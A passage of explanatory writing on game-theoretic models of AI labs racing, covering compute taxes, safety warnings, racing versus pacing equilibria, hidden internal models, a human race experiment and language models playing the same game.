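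If σ is zero, only the exposure is left, and any policy that slows the labs makes a catastrophe more likely. Even a safety subsidy could do this if it paid for work that produced no new knowledge and took computing power away from capability research. A regulator therefore needs some evidence that safety research is working before it can count on a slowdown to reduce risk. Gan's companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) likewise argues that a government can guarantee both a cap on monthly risk and a limit on delay only if it knows a minimum rate at which safety research will progress.

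### Compute prices and the safety tax

An earlier model looked at a cruder policy, which was to change the price of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each lab buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A lab's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Its safety s gives the odds that it avoids causing a disaster:

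s = A X_s^α p^(−θ), with p = B X_p^β

X_s and X_p are the amounts of computing power for safety and performance, and p is performance. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves, which the paper relates to the "safety tax". Multiplying both amounts by the same factor multiplies safety, s, by that factor raised to the power α − θβ. Increasing both in proportion therefore makes labs less safe when θ exceeds α/β.

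Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition applies to prices when the labs are identical. A higher price makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ exceeds α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a price rise makes labs halve the inputs they use for both safety and performance. The odds of avoiding a disaster then improve by about 19 per cent if θ is 1.5 and worsen by about 16 per cent if θ is 0.5. The effect of a tax on chips therefore depends on whether safety or performance benefits more from computing power, and there was little evidence on this in 2023.

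The paper also considers making computing power cheaper for one lab. These subsidies differ from the ones above because the lab can use the cheaper computing power to improve performance. A small subsidy often makes a disaster more likely, but a large enough one makes it very unlikely, because the favoured lab gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. Subsidising the more cautious lab can also raise the total risk if that lab fears disasters only somewhat more than its rival does, because the rival may neglect safety to keep up.

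Jensen and colleagues could not prove these claims, so they checked them numerically at many parameter values. Theorem 6 would not have helped because, even if θ is zero, no ordering of the choices makes all of their effects reinforce one another. A safer rival makes performance more rewarding, since the prize is more likely to survive, and a lab's own safety does the same. But a better-performing rival makes safety less rewarding, because the lab is less likely to win the prize that its safety protects. The researchers report that multiple equilibria were rare, but their method could miss some. It repeats best replies until they stop changing, which finds only one equilibrium from each starting point.

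Later models added time, which Jensen and colleagues had left out. In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up and delay is itself dangerous. In the companion paper, safety work can draw on customers' computing power as well as research. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms adjust their speeds continuously while safety improves at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds what is safe. If the danger grows in proportion to that excess, both firms racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety improves almost as fast as the firms can go. Paying for faster safety research may therefore not end a race.

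## Risk awareness and public warnings

Warnings change what a lab believes, whereas charges, subsidies and liability change what it gains or loses by going fast. Scientists and governments who publish evidence of danger usually hope that more "risk awareness" will slow development, but the phrase covers several beliefs, which do not all slow a lab down. A lab may come to think that going fast makes an accident more likely, or that an accident would do it more harm. It may also learn from the same news how powerful the technology is, or how far a rival has come.

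### Hazard, loss and news about the prize

Suppose each lab in the two-lab example believes that every unit of its own speed adds h to the probability of an accident in which it would lose D. At speed x_i it expects to lose hDx_i, so its marginal return to speed falls by hD. If h is 0.2 and D is 0.4, the belief works like a speed charge of 0.08 and lowers the highest equilibrium from 1 to 0.88. Doubling h or D raises the equivalent charge to 0.16, which leaves only the slowest equilibrium. A higher believed hazard or loss therefore passes the test and cannot raise the highest or lowest equilibrium.

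Both results depend on three conditions. First, the believed hazard has to rise with speed. A report that convinces labs that AI is ten percentage points more dangerous at every speed does not change the marginal return to speed. Second, the lab has to bear the believed loss, whether through its own business, through liability or because its leaders care about the victims. Third, the loss has to result from the lab's own speed. If a lab's leaders come to fear what a rival would do with the technology, the lab has more to lose by finishing second, and so more reason to hurry.

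News about the technology's power works differently. Suppose a warning persuades both labs that accidents are worse than they thought, by the equivalent of a charge of 0.08, and also that the benefit of speed is a fifth larger. The marginal return changes by

0.2(3x_j² − 2x_j³) − 0.08

which is negative against a slow rival and positive against a rival faster than about 0.43.

| What both labs learn | Change in marginal return, rival at 0 | Change in marginal return, rival at 1 | Lowest equilibrium | Middle equilibrium | Highest equilibrium |
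|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Speed is more dangerous | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Speed is more dangerous and more valuable | −0.08 | +0.12 | 0 | 0.47 | 1 |

The sign of the mixed warning's effect depends on the rival's speed, so A5 fails and the theorem does not apply. The warning leaves the racing equilibrium at full speed and can make it easier to reach. If two labs started at 0.49 and each responded to the other's last speed, they would slow to 0 without the warning and speed up to 1 with it. If both labs were already paying a charge of 0.08, the warning would raise the highest equilibrium from 0.88 back to 1.

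News about a rival's progress need not change payoffs. If a lab thought its rival was at 0.25 and learns that it is at 0.75, the lab's own best speed rises from 0.16 to 0.84. The equilibria stay the same, but the labs may now move toward a different one.

### Racing and pacing under a shared danger

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh show how the size of a danger can determine whether labs race, pace or could do either. Two labs choose speeds between 0 and 1 at every moment, and a lab's capability, A_i, is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or of society's preparedness, advances at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable lab is at or below the threshold. Above it, both labs face a common hazard that stays the same or rises as the gap widens, and a disaster ends both labs'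 profits for good. Until then lab i earns profit at the rate

e^(αA_i − βA_j), with α > β > 0

so its profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Development itself costs nothing, and the labs discount future profits at a rate r.

Racing means moving at speed 1 throughout. When two labs are level with each other and at the threshold, pacing means moving at speed g, which keeps both at the highest safe capability. Racing labs keep moving further above the threshold, so the hazard they face may keep changing. Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the actual hazard does.

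When both labs race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they take on the hazard. Racing together therefore pays more than pacing together if the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β). In that case pacing cannot last, because either lab can switch to racing and be sure of earning at least what joint racing pays, since its rival's speed cannot exceed 1.

A second cutoff determines whether racing can last. If a lab slightly ahead of a rival that will never slow down paces for a while, it avoids the hazard, but its profit grows more slowly by (1 − g)α, since the rival's growth hurts it equally either way. The leader therefore prefers to keep racing as long as the effective hazard is no more than (1 − g)α.

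With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table adds a discount rate of 3 and gives the value of each course per unit of the lab's initial profit. The fourth column is for a leader so far ahead that its rival never catches up.

| Effective hazard | Both labs race | Both labs pace | Pacing while the rival races for ever | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing only |
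| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Pacing only |

At 0.9, both labs would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that is on the threshold and 0.1 ahead. If it paces until its rival catches up and the rival then races on, the leader gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. By their formulas, if the rival instead started pacing once it had caught up, the leader would get about 0.370 from the same slowdown, more than it gets from racing.

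The equilibria in the table are Markov perfect, meaning that each lab's speed depends only on the current capabilities and threshold, and that no lab could gain by departing from its rule at any point. Even where the table reads "Pacing only", labs sometimes race. Under the pacing rule, a lab that is behind races until it catches up, and labs already far above the threshold keep racing because they would lose too much by waiting for safety. Labs that respond late to a warning may therefore race even when the hazard is above the upper cutoff.

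Other equilibria appear when labs can respond to the whole history of play. If the labs are patient enough, both do better in some of these equilibria than under pacing, because they take turns at risky development. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that racing is the only outcome at low hazards even when labs can respond to history, but the proof requires the discount rate plus the effective hazard to exceed (α² + β²)/(α − β). With these numbers that threshold is 5, well above the discount rate of 3.

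### How this differs from the theorem about extremal equilibria

These results do not come from Theorem 6, because Fudenberg and Koh do not assume that the labs' speeds are strategic complements, and in part of their model they are not. A leader is more willing to wait for a rival that is catching up quickly, so a slower follower can make the leader go faster.

The hazard also works differently from a charge. In the two-lab example, a charge gradually lowers the highest equilibrium from 1 to about 0.79 before eliminating it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 changes neither speed, so labs that race still go at 1 and labs that pace still go at g. The hazard instead determines which of the two is an equilibrium. As it rises, pacing becomes an equilibrium at 0.5, and racing stops being one above 1. Considering only these two, the fastest and slowest outcomes both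 move in the direction one would expect from Theorem 6. But that result comes from solving this particular model, and it sets no limits on the model's other equilibria.

Fudenberg and Koh find that three changes favour pacing, making it an equilibrium in more cases and racing in fewer. Two of them are a higher hazard and faster safety progress (a higher g), even though faster progress makes racing safer. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold, and the effective hazard is 0.9 when g is 0.5. Raising g to 0.75 lowers the effective hazard to about 0.54. But a racing lab also gains less on a pacing one, so the upper cutoff falls further, from 1 to 0.5. The effective hazard is now above the cutoff, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

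The third is patience. Racing gets more dangerous as it goes on, so labs that care more about the distant future give more weight to the worst of the danger. Warnings about a hazard that the labs can't influence, such as a disaster from some other source, can therefore encourage racing. Labs convinced that disaster is coming anyway have less future to protect, so the hazard enters their payoffs exactly as a higher discount rate would. If the proportional hazard is a third steeper than in the last example, the effective hazard is about 1.1, and racing is not an equilibrium. Adding a constant hazard of 1 that strikes whatever the labs do lowers the effective hazard of racing to about 0.92, and racing becomes an equilibrium again.

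### Believed hazard and true hazard

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the labs know the hazard. In practice, they act on their beliefs about it, while the number of disasters depends on the actual hazard. Interpreting the result that a higher hazard favours pacing therefore requires distinguishing the believed hazard from the actual one.

Suppose the hazard above the threshold is constant at 0.6 and the labs are racing. The chance of a disaster within one unit of time is 45 per cent. If the true hazard rises to 0.9 and the labs know it, racing is still an equilibrium, and if they keep racing the chance rises to 59 per cent. If only their belief rises to 0.9, the chance stays at 45 per cent. Neither change affects how racing labs behave until the believed hazard passes 1, so a campaign that raises their belief most of the way to 1 may not slow them down.

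Good news can be dangerous for the same reason. Suppose engineers reduce the true hazard from 1.2 to 0.9 and the labs learn of it. Labs that had been pacing on the threshold faced no risk, but racing is now an equilibrium again, and if they switch to it, they face a 59 per cent chance of disaster within one unit of time. The lower hazard makes people safer only if the labs keep pacing.

Exaggerated warnings could hold labs to a safe pace for a time. Labs that believe the hazard is 1.2 will pace from the threshold even if the true hazard is 0.3 and they would do better, by their own standards, racing. But labs run more tests on their systems than anyone else, and a lab that finds out it was misled may discount the next warning, even if that one is accurate.

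A warning also has to persuade both labs, and each has to expect that the warning has changed the other's behaviour. The hazard depends on the more capable lab, so if a lab is level with a rival that is determined to race, slowing down would put it behind without reducing the danger. Its best reply is to race, however high it believes the hazard to be.

### Hidden models

Labs' beliefs about each other's progress can also be out of date, because a lab may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A lab that secretly stops pacing can then build a lead before its rival notices, and the lead lasts even if the rival races in response.

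With the same numbers, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that labs can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. At a hazard of 1 or more, they can sustain it with any lag, because neither lab would want to race even if its rival never found out. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that labs could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators track it. Labs that fear the danger more need less information to trust one another, so awareness of the danger and knowledge of the rival partly substitute for each other.

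### Warnings that speed up a rival

Openness helps in that model because the labs have an understanding about pace, and information exposes a lab that breaks it. Without such an understanding, a rival may simply learn from the same information that it is behind. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) begins with a case from April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access and began helping defenders fix the flaws. Its disclosure had also shown competitors that it could build such a model, and Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

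Ding acknowledges that public records do not show whether the disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule. The evidence that labs react to news of progress is stronger. OpenAI has reported that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

In Ding's model, a lab tests its system and may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. It can publish a warning or stay silent. The warning proves the hazard and reveals nothing directly about the lab's progress. Defenders respond by protecting themselves, and a rival decides whether to keep to its planned pace or accelerate. The confirmed hazard makes acceleration more costly for the rival. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so the warning also suggests that the lab is ahead, which makes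 it more valuable to catch up while the market is still open. (If the lead were too large to close, the same news would discourage the rival.)

In Ding's numerical example, accelerating adds 10 to the rival's payoff if the other lab is advanced and nothing if it is not. It also subtracts 3, or 6 if the hazard is real. One project in five produces a dangerous finding. A lab has a 70 per cent chance of being advanced if it has such a finding and a 10 per cent chance if it does not, which gives 22 per cent overall.

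| What the rival knows | Chance that the lab is advanced | Rival's expected gain from accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | −1.4 |
| The hazard is real, with no hint of progress | 22% | −3.8 |
| The hazard is real, from a randomly chosen dangerous finding | 70% | +1.0 |

The hazard alone would deter the rival, but the news about progress more than offsets this. But labs choose whether to warn, and advanced labs lose more when a rival chases them (3 versus 1 in the example), so they stay silent more often. If the rival accelerated after every warning, so few advanced labs would warn that chasing would no longer be worthwhile. In equilibrium, the rival therefore accelerates after only some warnings, at a rate that leaves it indifferent.

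A subsidy for reporting raises that rate. The warning is already worth 0.75 to the lab, because defenders make an accident less likely, and the subsidy adds to that amount.

| Reporting subsidy | Advanced labs that warn | Other labs that warn | Warnings after which the rival accelerates | Change in accident probability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
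| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

The percentages of labs that warn include only labs with a dangerous finding. A larger subsidy leads more of the advanced labs to report, which would make a chase more attractive, so the rival accelerates more often until enough advanced labs stop reporting again. In the first three rows, the chance that a warning comes from an advanced lab is exactly 60 per cent. An official who checked only whether published warnings were still accurate and still came from the same mix of labs would not notice that the race had intensified.

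Each warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points through better defences, and each acceleration raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce risk on balance as long as the rival accelerates after fewer than three in four of them. Ding proves that warnings always reduce risk on balance when there is no subsidy, because a lab whose only gain from warning is a lower risk of accident would not accept the cost and the competition unless the protection outweighed the added danger. With a subsidy, warnings can increase risk on balance, and in the example they do so when the subsidy is above 4.2.

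A small subsidy can still be worthwhile because it lowers risk and, if it exceeds 0.25, eliminates a second equilibrium in which no lab warns. That equilibrium exists without a subsidy because each lab expects a rival to treat any warning as a sign of a large lead. Ding argues that one standard restriction on such beliefs rules it out even without a subsidy, though a weaker one does not.

In the example, results improve when labs can also report confidentially to a smaller group of defenders. With the subsidy at 3.25, about a third of the advanced labs that report use this private channel, and the rival accelerates after only 8 per cent of public warnings instead of 61 per cent. The reduction in accident probability grows more than sixfold, to 0.159 percentage points. These results assume that the channel never leaks.

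Theorem 6 cannot produce these results, because warning and accelerating do not reinforce each other. More warnings from advanced labs encourage the rival to accelerate, which in turn discourages the warnings. Ding's main conclusion does not depend on the simplifying assumptions about costs. If rivals have different costs of accelerating, a higher subsidy slightly changes the mix of labs that issue warnings but still raises the rate of acceleration. However, the model includes only one lab that can warn and one rival that makes a single decision, and nobody has measured how much competitors learn about a lab's progress from a real safety warning.

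### An experiment on risk in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, in which participants tended to copy an opponent's unsafe choices, was designed to test whether people slow down when speed becomes more dangerous. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. Unsafe development was faster and paid more in every round, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points. The winner then risked losing everything earned in the race. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

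The researchers had preregistered a comparison between the 60 and 90 per cent treatments, and found no difference. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 55.8 per cent of the time in the 60 per cent treatment and 56.4 per cent in the 90 per cent treatment. When the maximum was 10 per cent, they chose it 64.0 per cent of the time. That gap is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but the researchers added the 10 per cent treatment later and recruited a different mix of people for it. About 69 per cent of its participants were South African, against 23 per cent in the 60 per cent treatment. Once the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the effect of the treatment is no longer significant.

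The rules may explain part of this. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, with the maximum risk at 90 per cent, a player who always plays safe against an opponent who does the same ties and gets 59 points. Against the same opponent, a player who always chooses unsafe development expects about 12 points. A player who chooses it just once wins by half a step, faces a setback risk of only 10 per cent, and expects about 99. The first unsafe choice raises the expected score at every level of risk the researchers tried, so even a player who calculated perfectly would not always have played safe.

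The effect of being ahead or behind depended on what both players had done in the previous round. In the statistical model that showed the strongest effect, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter if both had chosen safely. The same estimates imply that a lead raised the odds by nearly a fifth if the player had chosen unsafely and the opponent safely. Players who took risks tended to get ahead and keep taking risks.

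The experiment provides little evidence about public warnings, because it varied only the private hazard, participants knew the exact risk from the start, and learning the risk told them nothing about the value of the prize. Within those limits, the results suggest that raising the hazard can have much less effect than one might hope from the marginal-return test, at least when a tiny lead wins the whole prize.

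### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. The table shows the share of unsafe choices for the five models they ran in a common baseline, and for humans. The human figures exclude the first round.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
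| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Google's three models became steadily safer as the risk rose, but OpenAI's two did not. Claude Opus 5, which the researchers tested separately, chose unsafe development almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Each figure for a model in the table comes from only ten races, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

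Falling behind had no consistent effect either. In races among three to five copies of GPT-5 nano, leaders chose unsafe development 20 per cent of the time and players in last place 33 per cent. When the researchers told the model that it was running a company whose chief liked risk, the pattern reversed, with leaders choosing it 63 per cent of the time and players in last place 50 per cent. Pham and colleagues suspect that this is because players take the lead by making unsafe moves. For GPT-5.4 nano, position made almost no difference.

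Persona instructions affected unsafe play more than the risk did. Switching from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human participants, measured willingness to take risks was almost unrelated to their choices in the race.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test to a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and the expected payoff 17 per cent. The models also played with less variety than people did. When the researchers sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, all eleven occurred among people, while 95 per cent of GPT-5 nano's games fell into three. These models are therefore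 poor stand-ins for the people who run AI labs. But their results show that players given the same payoffs and risk warning can respond in opposite ways. A theoretical model that gives every lab the same best-reply curve leaves this out.
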